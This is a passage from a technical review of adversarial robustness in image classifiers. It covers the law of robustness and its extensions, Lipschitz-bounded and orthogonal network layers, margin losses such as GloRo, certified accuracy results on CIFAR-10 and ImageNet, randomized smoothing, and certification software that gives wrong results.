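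The formulas give little information about actual datasets. Li and colleagues cite an estimate of k for MNIST of about 10 dimensions. With that value and the measured separation of MNIST, their lower bound, (2r·√(d/k))^(−k/2), is less than one weight, while the upper bound is more than 10^130 weights if the hidden constants are 1. For CIFAR-10, the lower bound exceeds one weight only if k is above 138, but one published estimate of k for ImageNet, whose images are more varied, is about 40. The upper bound also assumes that the attacker stays on the manifold, but a PGD attack can leave it.

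### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, studied how smooth a function with p weights can be if it fits noisy training data. The labels are numbers between −1 and 1. The noise level σ² is the average variance of the label once the input is known, which is the mean squared error that even the best possible predictor would have. Their law states that, with high probability, any function whose training error is at most σ² − η has a Lipschitz constant of

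L ≥ C · (η/σ) · √(nd/p)

where C includes unspecified constants and logarithmic factors. A function with a training error below σ² has memorized some of the noise. To do that with a Lipschitz constant near 1, it needs about n·d weights, d times as many as fitting alone would require by the usual count of one weight per label.

The law assumes that the distribution of inputs satisfies isoperimetry, or is a mixture of distributions that do. Isoperimetry means that for every function f with Lipschitz constant L and every t ≥ 0,

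P( |f(x) − average of f| ≥ t ) ≤ 2 · exp( −d·t² / (2cL²) )

for some constant c. In other words, a smooth function of many variables has almost the same value at almost every input. With d = 3,072, c = 1 and L = 1, fewer than one input in two million has a value more than 0.1 from the average. With L = 10, the bound is above 1 and rules out nothing. Uniform distributions on a sphere or a cube satisfy isoperimetry if one scales them to a diameter of about 1.

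The main idea of the proof is simplest when the labels are random, +1 or −1, and the function has to fit them exactly:

1. Take one function with Lipschitz constant L. Its values cluster around their average, so they can't often be +1 and also often be −1. The rarer of the two values has a probability of at most about exp(−d/L²).
2. About half of the n inputs have the corresponding label. The chance that the function fits all of them is therefore at most about exp(−nd/L²), ignoring constants in the exponent.
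3. A network with p weights, each stored to limited precision, can represent about e^p different functions.
4. The chance that any of these functions fits the data is at most about exp(p − nd/L²). This is tiny unless p is at least nd/L², which means that L is at least √(nd/p).

The bound is nearly the best possible. For inputs spread out on a sphere, one can place a smooth bump of height yᵢ at each training input xᵢ and add the bumps up. This takes n(d + 1) weights and gives a Lipschitz constant that does not grow with n or d. Projecting the inputs onto a hundredth of the dimensions first reduces the number of weights to about a hundredth, but it leaves the inputs a tenth as far apart and makes the Lipschitz constant ten times larger.

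### Applying the law to CIFAR-10

If C and η/σ are both 1, the law gives these lower bounds for the 50,000 training images:

| Weights | √(nd/p) |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 12.4 |
| 10 million | 3.9 |
| 79 million | 1.4 |
| 154 million | 1.0 |

The table suggests that many networks are somewhat too small to be smooth only if the bound's constants are ignored. Bubeck and Sellke state the constants only in the version for a finite set of functions, where the bound has an additional factor of η/100. This factor reduces 12.4 to at most 0.12, and the logarithmic factors for deep networks reduce it further.

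The number of colour values may also be the wrong dimension to use. Bubeck and Sellke hope that the law holds with a smaller effective dimension, and test this on MNIST using results from Mądry and colleagues. In those experiments, robust test accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 weights and reached 95% at about 3 million. For an effective dimension between 15 and 150, n·d is between 1 and 10 million. Bubeck and Sellke call this discussion highly speculative, but note that n·d is closer to the observed network sizes than the classical rule of one weight per training example.

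For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke assume an effective dimension about a hundred times smaller than the number of pixels and estimate that 10 to 100 billion weights are needed. The robust networks of the time had 0.1 to 1 billion, so they suggest that robust ImageNet models may not exist yet because networks are too small. However, they also cite the estimate of about 40 effective dimensions, which gives 560 million weights for 14 million images. Some networks were already that large. Using 40 dimensions for CIFAR-10 would likewise reduce n·d from 154 million to 2 million. Bubeck and Sellke warn that such estimates of dimension may be too low for their purposes, because data that occupy a small region behave as if they had more dimensions.

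The scale of the inputs makes an even larger difference, according to a calculation that is not in their paper. The law uses a scale on which the space of images has a diameter of about 1. The CIFAR-10 cube has an ℓ2 diameter of 55, so dividing all distances by 55 turns the usual ℓ2 radius of 0.5 into 0.009. A function with values of 1 and −1 at the data is robust at that radius if its Lipschitz constant is below 111. Setting √(nd/p) to 111 gives only 12,500 weights. If the photographs fill a region with a diameter of only 10, the result is about 380,000, still far below the size of the leading robust networks. The law requires n·d weights only if the function must be smooth over distances comparable to those between the images.

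The law also requires noisy labels, which conflicts with Yang and colleagues' condition. If the classes are r-separated, every input has exactly one correct label, so σ² is zero and the law does not apply. Bubeck and Sellke acknowledge that without noise, a smooth function with few weights could reach perfect accuracy. They suggest treating the error rate of reasonably good ordinary networks as the noise level, but this interpretation is not part of the theorem. They also point out that the law does not constrain a network if training stops once its error reaches the noise level, and cite Rice and colleagues' work on early stopping as support.

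### Versions with weaker assumptions

Wu, Huang and Zhang dropped isoperimetry and assumed only that the inputs lie in a ball of radius 1, in any norm. The lower bound then weakens from √(nd/p) to √(n/p). They conclude that about n weights, rather than n·d, may be enough for a smooth fit. But a weaker lower bound that holds for all distributions doesn't show that fewer weights suffice for any particular distribution.

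They also proved a bound that holds for functions of any size. If the training error on n points in a bounded d-dimensional space is below the noise level, the Lipschitz constant is at least of order n^(1/d). This is because the points can't all be further apart than about n^(−1/d), and noise can give close neighbours different labels. They call this a curse of big data because the bound grows with n. For CIFAR-10, however, 50,000^(1/3,072) is only 1.004, and the constants in the theorem reduce the bound to less than 0.002. Reaching n^(1/d) = 10 would take 10^3,072 images. The bound therefore gives no reason to expect more photographs to make networks less robust, and in the experiments with additional data, networks became more robust.

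Bubeck and Sellke proved their law under the assumption that the weights are not extremely large, and they constructed three-layer networks with unbounded weights that violate it. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) proves that the law holds for two-layer ReLU networks with weights of any size, up to a logarithmic factor. In these networks, a smooth fit needs about one neuron per training example.

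*Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) covers distributions that cluster less tightly around the average, and functions with several outputs, such as the ten scores of a CIFAR-10 classifier. With K outputs, the bound on the ordinary Lipschitz constant can be smaller by a factor of √K, which is about 3 for CIFAR-10. The extensions still require noisy labels, and none of them determines the effective dimension of photographs.

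### Stable classifiers and the number of weights

Rescaling a network's scores changes its Lipschitz constant but not its predictions, so *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) reformulates the law in terms of the decision boundary. It defines class stability as the average ℓ2 distance from an input to the nearest point that the classifier labels differently. This definition also works for classifiers without a continuous score function.

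Their theorem covers a finite family of classifiers, where p is the logarithm of the family's size and is at least n. It assumes isoperimetry, some mild conditions on the shape of the classes, and that even the best classifier in the family has a positive error rate on the distribution. If a classifier's training error is lower than this rate by a fixed amount, its class stability, or average distance from the boundary, is at most about √(p/(nd)), apart from constants and a small term of order 1/√d. For a classifier to fit the data this well and keep a constant class stability, p must be at least of order nd.

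For networks with continuously adjustable weights, von Berg and colleagues need a stronger measure than class stability. Two networks can have nearly equal weights but opposite predictions, such as those with scores 0.001·tanh(x) and −0.001·tanh(x). Class stability cannot rule this out, because both classifiers change class only at x = 0. The researchers therefore use normalized co-stability, the average size of the score divided by its Lipschitz constant. In the two-class case, this is the average radius certified by a global Lipschitz constant, so it is never larger than class stability. It has the same upper limit of order √(p/(nd)), with an additional logarithmic factor.

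The limit is less restrictive than it sounds. When p = n, the limit for CIFAR-10 is 1/√3,072, or 0.018. This is a distance of about 1 on the original scale of the images, twice the usual ℓ2 radius. Von Berg and colleagues call classifiers of this size necessarily unstable, but this instability is relative to the diameter of the input space. The measure also averages over all inputs, including misclassified ones, so a high value does not imply high robust accuracy.

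They trained fully connected networks with four or eight hidden layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, until training accuracy reached at least 99%. To measure class stability, they attacked each image at increasing radii until its predicted class changed. For normalized co-stability, they bounded the Lipschitz constant with ECLipsE, a method by Xu and Sivaranjani. On CIFAR-10, both measures rose with the width of the fully connected networks and followed test accuracy, whereas the weight norms did not. Class stability also rose with width in networks whose activation function jumps from 0 to 1, which have no finite Lipschitz constant.

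These results agree with the theorem but don't test it closely. The theorem only sets an upper limit on stability, so stability need not rise when the limit does. The eight-layer CIFAR-10 networks had between about 1 and 36 million weights, fewer than n·d, yet their stability was already levelling off. Von Berg and colleagues expect this once a network approaches the best classifier of its type, which would mean that the number of weights was no longer the main constraint. Test accuracy was only around 50%, and the networks had no adversarial training. Wu, Chen and colleagues had found that wider networks were less stable when trained with TRADES and a fixed penalty, so the effect of width depends on the training method.

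Von Berg and colleagues leave open whether having enough weights also guarantees stability. They cite Bombari and colleagues, who proved that it does for one simplified model of network training but showed that it does not for another.

### Whether the law bears on robust test accuracy

The law connects training error with the Lipschitz constant, but the shortfall on CIFAR-10 concerns attacks on test images. Bubeck and Sellke called the relationship between these quantities a "fantastic open problem". More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, tried to connect them, beginning with a simple argument. If a function has Lipschitz constant L and a mean squared training error of T, an attack with radius ε can raise its training error to at most (√T + Lε)². Its error on new data is at least σ², because no function can predict noise. The gap between test and training error under attack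 is therefore at least

σ² − (√T + Lε)²

With σ² = 0.1, T = 0.01, L = 1 and ε = 0.1, the gap is at least 0.06. With L = 3, the formula gives a negative number, so it doesn't guarantee a gap.

This gap comes entirely from memorized noise. In the example, it is at least 0.09 without any attack, so the formula does not explain why attacks succeed more often on test images than on training images.

More and colleagues then use Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a family of functions can fit random labels. Very smooth functions fit random labels poorly, which limits how far their training and test errors can differ. A function with a large gap between these errors must therefore have a large Lipschitz constant. More and colleagues obtain a lower bound on this constant of order n^(1/d) for the whole family of bounded Lipschitz functions, the same order as Wu, Huang and Zhang's bound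 without an attacker.

They also derive a lower bound for only those functions with a small loss under attack on the whole distribution. This bound depends on the perturbation radius and on a term that shrinks as 1/√n. They conclude that the order of the bound changes when it covers only functions that training might reach.

The change weakens the bound. For a fixed radius ε, the bound now approaches (σ − √T)/ε as n increases, or about 2.2 in the example, instead of growing without limit. At that value of L, the guaranteed gap is zero. The contrast between the two results also seems smaller than More and colleagues suggest, because both proofs use the same formula for the gap, which includes ε. Their n^(1/d) result appears to hold only when Lε is small.

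For CIFAR-10, the new bound is almost certainly uninformative. It is positive only if η exceeds n^(−1/d) multiplied by an unspecified constant. But η is below 1, while n^(−1/d) is 0.996 and one step of the proof alone contributes a factor of about 17 to the constant. The paper contains no experiments and covers squared error, not classification. More and colleagues note that their bound does not involve the number of weights. Their work therefore does not show that a larger network would have higher robust accuracy on test images.

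### Training methods or expressive power

Yang and colleagues' experiment with networks trained on the test images cannot settle the dispute, which is about all the other images the distribution could produce. Their networks were robust on nearly every image, but Li and colleagues' theory also predicts that a moderately large network can fit a finite set of images robustly.

Li and colleagues' hard classes are weak evidence that network size is the obstacle in practice, because an algorithm would run out of data before size became a limit, as in Prach and Lampert's construction. Li and colleagues' theorem does show that even unlimited data would not be enough for a small network, but researchers have nowhere near that much.

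Human performance is also some evidence that classifying photographs robustly doesn't require an exponentially large network. In a small study by Bartoldson and colleagues, people classified attacked CIFAR-10 images with about 90% accuracy, and a human brain has vastly fewer than 10^300 connections. The comparison is imperfect because the attacks were designed to fool a network, and people might do worse against attacks designed for them.

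Network size matters. Mądry and colleagues' smallest MNIST networks failed completely, and larger networks were more robust in Rice and colleagues' experiments. But Bartoldson and colleagues trained a smaller network on more images and surpassed an earlier network more than three times its size, so a lack of expressive power cannot explain why the larger network did worse.

The evidence that training methods are to blame for the gap is also incomplete. Better methods have raised robust accuracy, so earlier networks were less robust than their size allowed, but no one has shown that a network of current size could be robust on nearly all photographs. In the formula that Bartoldson and colleagues fitted to their results, the part of the loss due to limited size shrinks as a power of the number of weights. If that trend continues, closing most of the gap will take much larger networks and more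 data, but the number of weights needed will not be exponential in the images' 3,072 dimensions.

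## Networks built to keep a known Lipschitz bound

Adversarial training makes a network hard to attack, but the network's provable Lipschitz bounds remain far too large for a useful certificate. In *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with several methods. They attacked each version with PGD at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, or 0.141. Within this radius, an attacker can change one colour value by 36 levels, or all 3,072 values by about two thirds of a level each.

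| Training method | Global bound | Average local bound | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,520,000,000 | 481,000,000 | 87.7% | 35.9% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training | 22,700 | 18,500 | 80.7% | 70.8% | 0.0% |
| TRADES | 18,200 | 13,200 | 80.0% | 72.3% | 0.0% |
| BCP | 11.4 | 11.1 | 65.7% | 60.8% | 51.3% |
| Huang and colleagues' method | 7.9 | 6.7 | 70.7% | 64.8% | 54.3% |

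With a local bound of 13,200, the TRADES network would need a margin of more than 2,600 for a certificate at this radius. Huang and colleagues ran a leading verification program on a similar adversarially trained network, and the program certified none of the test images. Such a network may be robust on most of them, but nobody can prove it. The last two methods in the table compute a provable bound at every training step and include it in the loss. Other researchers build the layers so that the bound holds for any weights that training produces.

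### Layers that cannot enlarge a change

If no layer can enlarge a change in its input, neither can the whole network, so its Lipschitz constant is at most 1. There are several ways to bring a weight matrix down to a norm of 1. Suppose its singular values, the factors by which it stretches different directions, are 2, 1 and 0.5:

- Spectral normalization divides the matrix by its largest singular value, which gives 1, 0.5 and 0.25.
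- Spectral capping, which Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, developed, lowers only the values above the limit, which gives 1, 1 and 0.5.
- Orthogonalization sets all of them to 1.

If ten layers each scale a direction by 0.5, it shrinks about a thousandfold, and any margin that depends on it shrinks too. Orthogonal matrices avoid this because they preserve the length of every vector. They also remove the main weakness of the product bound, which is loose when neighbouring layers stretch different directions, because orthogonal layers stretch no direction more than another.

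Björck iteration, which Luo and colleagues trace to a 1971 paper by Björck and Bowie, turns an arbitrary square matrix of full rank into an orthogonal one. In a network, it works as follows:

1. Take a matrix θ that training may adjust freely, and scale it so that its largest singular value is at most 1. Call the result W.
2. Replace W by W(I + ½(I − WᵀW)), where I is the identity matrix. If W is already orthogonal, WᵀW equals I and nothing changes.
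3. Repeat step 2 several times, and use the final W as the layer's weights.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss back through all of these steps, and adjust θ.

Step 2 keeps the matrix's singular vectors and changes each singular value s to (3s − s³)/2. Repeating this step takes a singular value of 0.5 to 0.688, 0.869, 0.975, 0.9991 and then 0.999999. Near 1, each round roughly squares the remaining error. Stopping early is safe because singular values between 0 and 1 approach 1 from below, so the layer's norm never exceeds 1. Without the scaling in step 1, the iteration can fail. For example, a singular value of 3 becomes −9, and its magnitude then grows without limit.

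Brau and colleagues point out that step 2 is also one step of gradient descent on the penalty ‖WᵀW − I‖², which Cissé and colleagues used in 2017 to encourage orthogonal layers. The four steps above enforce orthogonality because the classification loss changes only θ, which the network never uses directly. When the penalty is used instead, the classification loss pulls W away from orthogonality at every update, and the network uses the resulting matrix.

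Convolutional layers are harder, because making each small kernel orthogonal does not make the whole convolution orthogonal. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, use a Fourier transform, which splits a convolution into one small matrix per frequency. They make each of these matrices orthogonal with the formula

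W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

where V is a narrow matrix that training adjusts freely. W reverses the part of a vector that lies in the span of V's columns and leaves the rest unchanged, like a mirror. If V is the single column (1, 1), for example, W turns (3, 4) into (−4, −3), and both have length 5. The formula needs no iteration, so there is no error from stopping early. A single layer of this kind cannot represent every orthogonal matrix, but a network contains many such layers.

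*LipNeXt* avoids both the free matrix and the convolution. Its weights start out orthogonal, and each training update multiplies them by another orthogonal matrix close to the identity. To mix information between neighbouring pixels, the network shifts some of its channels by one position. The paper proves that a convolution on a single channel, with the image wrapped around at its edges, preserves all lengths only if its kernel has one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution can only shift the image and possibly change its sign.

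### Why sorting works better than ReLU

Orthogonal layers preserve lengths, but the ReLUs between them do not, because they turn every negative number into zero, which erases any change from one negative number to another. The next layer can make up for this loss with larger weights in an unconstrained network, but not in one whose layers all have a norm of at most 1.

The function |x| shows how ReLUs can reduce a network's slope. The first layer can map x to the pair (x, −x)/√2, which has the same length as x. ReLUs set one of the two numbers to zero, and a last layer with weights (1, 1)/√2 then outputs |x|/2. This output has the right shape but half the slope, so the network's margins and certificates are half as large as they could be.

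GroupSort, an activation function that Anil and colleagues introduced in 2019, sorts the numbers within small groups. Sorting only rearranges the numbers, so it keeps the vector's length. With groups of two, GroupSort is called MaxMin, and it turns the pair (x, −x)/√2 into (|x|, −|x|)/√2. A last layer with weights (1, −1)/√2 then outputs |x| exactly. *LipNeXt* uses a simpler function, which takes the absolute value in a chosen share of the channels.

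In Huang and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, replacing ReLU with MaxMin raised the certified accuracy of GloRo, a training method described below, from 49.3% to 58.4%, and its clean accuracy from 70.7% to 77.0%. The same change raised the certified accuracy of their own method from 54.3% to 60.7%.

### Losses that demand a margin

A small Lipschitz constant produces valid certificates, but the certified radii are close to zero unless training also produces large margins. Once the correct class is well ahead, increasing the margin further barely reduces ordinary cross-entropy loss. A common remedy is to subtract a fixed amount from the correct class's score before computing the loss, which keeps the loss high until the correct class leads by more than that amount.

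GloRo, by Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, builds the certificate into the classifier itself. It adds an extra class, ⊥, which means that the network abstains. If the network predicts class j, the score of ⊥ is

max over i ≠ j of [ F_i(x) + (K_i + K_j) · ε ]

where K_i is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of score i. This is the score that the most dangerous rival would need if class j lost as much as possible within the radius and the rival gained as much as possible. When class j still beats ⊥, no perturbation within ε can change the prediction.

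Take the invented cat photograph from the section on certificates, with scores of 5.2 for cat, 3.2 for dog and 1.0 for frog, and K = 4 for every class. Its certified radius is 0.25. The ordinary cross-entropy loss is 0.14, and multiplying all the scores by ten would reduce it almost to zero. With the extra class, the effect of scaling depends on the radius:

| ε | Score of ⊥ | Output | Loss | Loss with all scores ten times larger |
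|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.2 + 8 × 0.2 = 4.8 | cat | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| 0.3 | 3.2 + 8 × 0.3 = 5.6 | ⊥ | 0.97 | 4.02 |

At ε = 0.3, larger scores make the loss worse, because the Lipschitz bounds grow with them, which increases ⊥'s lead. The network can reduce the loss to near zero only by increasing the margin relative to the bounds. No training image has ⊥ as its correct label, so standard training software can minimize this loss without changes. Leino and colleagues also tried a version modelled on TRADES that uses the bound instead of searching for a harmful perturbation.

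Lai and colleagues argue that a network with a small Lipschitz constant cannot have a large margin at every image, so training should not spend effort on images that are already safe. Their loss multiplies the cross-entropy by (1 − p)^β, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct class, after a handicap. With β = 2, an image at p = 0.5 keeps a quarter of its loss and one at p = 0.9 keeps a hundredth. On CIFAR-100, this raised the median certified radius from 0.258 to 0.284. On CIFAR-10, their larger network gained 0.4 percentage points of certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 but lost 0.5 points at 108/255.

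### Tightening the bound around each image

Huang and colleagues replace the global bound with a local one for every training image, leaving out neurons whose output cannot change within the ball. Muthukumar and Sulam, and Xu and Sivaranjani, use the same idea to analyse trained networks. Here it becomes part of training:

1. For each image, compute an interval that contains every value that each neuron's input can take within the radius.
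2. Find the ReLUs whose interval lies entirely at or below zero. They output zero throughout the ball.
3. For each of these neurons, delete the row of weights that leads into it and the column that leads out of it. Deleting rows or columns can never increase a matrix's largest singular value.
4. Multiply the largest singular values of the reduced matrices to get the local bound.
5. Use this bound to compute the worst scores possible within the radius, and train on those.

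They also give each ReLU a trainable upper limit. A neuron's output is constant when its input is above this limit, just as it is when the input is below zero, so step 3 can delete more. An additional penalty pushes neurons' inputs into one of these two ranges.

Their small example has three inputs and three layers. The first two layers each multiply their inputs by 3, 2 and 1, the last adds up the results, and every ReLU has an upper limit of 1. The product of the layer norms is 3 × 3 × √3, or about 15.6. Around the input (1, −1, 0), with a radius of 0.1, the first neuron receives between 2.7 and 3.3, so it stays at its upper limit. The second receives between −2.2 and −1.8, so it stays at zero. Only the third can vary, and the same is true in the second layer. The remaining weights give a local bound of 1 × 1 × 1 = 1, which is the exact local constant. The true global constant is about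 9.9.

On CIFAR-10, at a radius of 36/255, the method certified 54.3% of the test images in the best of three runs and 54.0% on average, compared with 51.3% for BCP. Clean accuracy rose by 5 percentage points. Applying the local bound to a finished BCP network raised its certified accuracy only to 51.8%, so most of the gain depends on training with the bound. Each pass through the training data took 70 seconds instead of 26.

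After training, however, the local bound was 6.7, only 15% smaller than the global bound of 7.9. The global bound alone certified 51.0% of the test images. Training had made the network less steep nearly everywhere, as Leino and colleagues had predicted for networks trained with a global bound.

### Whether a global bound is enough

Leino and colleagues argue that local bounds have no advantage in principle. They prove that if local constants certify a finite set of points at radius ε, there is another classifier that gives those points the same labels and certifies all of them with its global constant. For two classes, the argument runs as follows:

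1. Any two of the points with different labels are more than 2ε apart, because robustness at radius ε is impossible otherwise.
2. Assign every location in the input space to its nearest point, which divides the space into cells. The decision boundary consists of the walls between cells with different labels.
3. Each point is more than ε from this boundary, because a wall lies halfway between two points.
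4. Let the score be the signed distance to the boundary. Its local constant is 1 everywhere, the same as its global constant. Every point has a score larger than ε in size, so the global constant certifies all of them.

The construction resembles Yang and colleagues' function for separated classes, but it covers only a finite set of points, so it gives no guarantee about new images. Leino and colleagues add that training may not find a network that behaves this way, and that a computed global bound may be far above the true constant even when that constant is small enough.

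A global bound also saves computation. The program calculates it once after training, and each certificate then takes no more computation than an ordinary prediction. A local bound needs a new calculation for every image. Huang and colleagues had to calculate local bounds for only 13.8% of the test set because they skipped images that the global bound already certified and those that PGD could successfully attack. Lai and colleagues' BRONet and the network in *LipNeXt* both rely on global bounds.

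### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The table gives CIFAR-10 results, in percent, from Lai and colleagues and from *LipNeXt*. All radii are in the ℓ2 norm. AOL is an older network by Prach and Lampert with nearly orthogonal layers.

| Network | Weights | Generated images | Clean | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136 million | no | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
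| BRONet | 68 million | no | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | no | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| BRONet | 68 million | yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

Even the best of these networks has a certified accuracy at radius 108/255 (about 0.42) that is less than two thirds of its clean accuracy. The ranking also depends on the radius. Among the networks trained without generated images, AOL has the lowest certified accuracy at 36/255 and the highest at 108/255, because its training favours large margins over clean accuracy.

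The choice of orthogonal layer matters less than these differences suggest. Lai and colleagues tested seven kinds of layer in the same overall design, with the same loss and generated images. Certified accuracy at 36/255 ranged only from 76.4% to 78.3%. The layer with the lowest accuracy used so much memory that the network could fit only two of them, instead of six or twelve. By comparison, adding generated images raised BRONet's certified accuracy by 7.7 percentage points.

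On ImageNet, two radii are common, and a network for the larger one needs different training settings.

| Network | Weights | Generated images | ℓ2 radius | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 86 million | no | 36/255 | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| BRONet | 86 million | yes | 36/255 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LiResNet | 51 million | no | 1 | 18.8% | 14.2% |
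| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

*LipNeXt* reports a lead of 3 percentage points over earlier work at a radius of 36/255. But its lead over BRONet with generated images is only half a point, although LipNeXt has more than twenty times as many weights. At a radius of 1, it leads LiResNet, an earlier Lipschitz-bounded network, by 8 points.

These figures cannot be compared with the 73.71% robust accuracy of the leading network on RobustBench, which is for an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. A perturbation within that radius can have an ℓ2 length of 1.74, about twelve times 36/255. Huang and colleagues' measurements allow a comparison at the same norm and radius. Their MaxMin network had 77.4% clean accuracy, 70.4% accuracy under PGD and 60.7% certified accuracy. TRADES, with a similar architecture, had 80.0% clean accuracy and 72.3% under PGD, but no certified accuracy.

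At this small radius, enforcing the bound reduced accuracy under PGD attack by about two points, and certified accuracy was a further ten points lower. The comparison could change at a larger radius, since certified accuracy falls steeply as the radius grows.

### Whether expressivity explains the shortfall

Limiting a network's Lipschitz constant to 1 rules out steeper functions, but a smooth classifier for separated classes does not need to be steep. The important question is whether such networks can approximate every function within that limit, and Brau and colleagues review the known results. Anil and colleagues proved that GroupSort networks can do this for functions with one output, but their proof uses the ℓ∞ norm and does not carry over directly to the ℓ2 norm used in the certificates above. Networks that simply stack norm-limited layers with ReLUs cannot, as the example of |x| suggests.

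In 2025, Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb proved that ReLU networks regain this ability if they are residual networks, in which each layer adds its result to its input. Such networks with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 can approximate, as closely as desired, any single-output function whose Lipschitz constant is also at most 1, on any closed and bounded set of inputs. For two classes, this includes Yang and colleagues' function multiplied by r, which has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 and an absolute value of at least r at every data point. A network that stays within 0.01 of that function certifies every data point up to a distance of r − 0.01.

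The theorem shows that a limit of 1 does not by itself make robust classification impossible for such networks. But it does not establish how many weights the approximation needs, which could be an enormous number, as the previous section explained, or that training can find the right ones. Brau and colleagues know of no such theorem for functions with several outputs, such as the ten scores of a CIFAR-10 classifier.

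Lai and colleagues nevertheless attribute part of the difficulty to limited capacity. They prove that the training loss, which counts images with small margins as partly wrong, is at least the error rate on new data minus twice the network's Rademacher complexity, apart from a small term. A small Lipschitz constant L limits this complexity. But the result only links training loss to error on new data, and a smooth network that made no errors on new data would also satisfy it. The bound on complexity, which is L times the average length of an image divided by the required margin, is also too large to be informative here. CIFAR-10 images have an average length of roughly 30, so L = 1 and a required margin of 1 give a bound of about 30, while the complexity of a loss between 0 and 1 never exceeds 1.

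Capacity seems to matter more on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. In *LipNeXt*'s experiments on 400 ImageNet classes, making the layers of a 32-layer network four times as wide raised clean accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7% and certified accuracy at a radius of 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%, with no sign of levelling off. Extra depth helped less, and going from 64 to 128 layers left certified accuracy at about 27%. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, the larger network did better at a radius of 36/255, but the smaller one did better at the two larger radii, so it cannot have lacked the capacity for them.

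### Randomized smoothing and attention

Randomized smoothing imposes a Lipschitz limit on a classifier without changing its layers. It adds random noise with standard deviation σ to the image many times, classifies each noisy copy, and outputs the class with the most votes. Brau and colleagues explain why this gives a certificate. If p is the probability that a noisy copy receives a given class, and Ψ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve, then Ψ⁻¹(p) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of ℓ2 distance. This holds for any classifier, however steep. The certified radius is (σ/2) · [Ψ⁻¹(p_A) − Ψ⁻¹(p_B)], where p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the two leading classes. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.64. A larger σ lowers the Lipschitz limit but makes the noisy copies harder to classify. The program cannot compute the probabilities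 exactly and estimates them from many noisy copies, so the certificate holds only with a chosen level of confidence.

Attention, the central operation of transformers, has no finite Lipschitz constant on unbounded inputs, because it multiplies inputs by weights that depend on products of inputs. For example, suppose three items have the values 0, a and −a, and the first attends to all three, with products of values as the attention scores. A small change in the first item changes its output (1 + 2a²)/3 times as much. This factor is 67 for a = 10 and 6,667 for a = 100. If the inputs stay within a fixed range, the constant is finite but can still be very large. Researchers have replaced the products with distances or rescaled the scores, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

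Newhouse and colleagues modified attention so that it has a finite Lipschitz constant and limited the norms of all weight matrices during training. Their transformer with 145 million weights and a bound below 10 correctly predicted 21% of the words or word pieces in internet text, compared with 39.4% for an unconstrained baseline. To match the baseline, they had to let the bound rise to 10^264, which is useless for certification. The true constant is probably far smaller. In one large batch of text, the largest internal value was 160 in this network and 148,480 in the baseline, so the signals grew far less than the bound permits.

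### Certificates that are wrong

Many programs, including GloRo's, estimate each layer's norm by power iteration, which approaches the true norm from below. It repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose until the vector points in the direction the matrix stretches most. For a matrix with singular values of 1 and 0.95, two rounds from a vector halfway between the two directions give an estimate of 0.98, when the true norm is 1. If ten layers all have this error, the product of their norms is 18% too small and the certified radius is 22% too large.

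Training on such estimates can also produce a network with very low certified accuracy. When Huang and colleagues trained with only two rounds of the iteration from a random start, the network reached 76.7% clean accuracy and 69.0% under PGD, but its certified accuracy was 0.5% when they evaluated it with the iteration run to convergence. Training with ten rounds raised certified accuracy to 51.6%. Brau and colleagues recommend Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above, so stopping early makes the certificate smaller but never invalid.

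Layers that are orthogonal in theory can fail in a similar way. Lai and colleagues cite earlier findings that a popular construction based on truncating an infinite series can produce layers with a norm above 1. They found that another construction, based on Newton's method, lost orthogonality with some starting weights even in 64-bit arithmetic. *LipNeXt* also truncates a series in its updates, but corrects the accumulated error by restoring exact orthogonality after each pass through the data.

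Rounding affects every method, because the theorems concern real numbers and computers store only a limited number of digits. *LipNeXt* trains in bfloat16, a format with two to three significant decimal digits, to save time and memory. Brau and colleagues warn that *LipNeXt*'s bound then depends on the arithmetic of the whole program, not only that of the final certification step. To avoid such errors, Tobler and colleagues, who found the flaws in GloRo's software, wrote a certifier in Dafny, a language that can check a proof that a program is correct.
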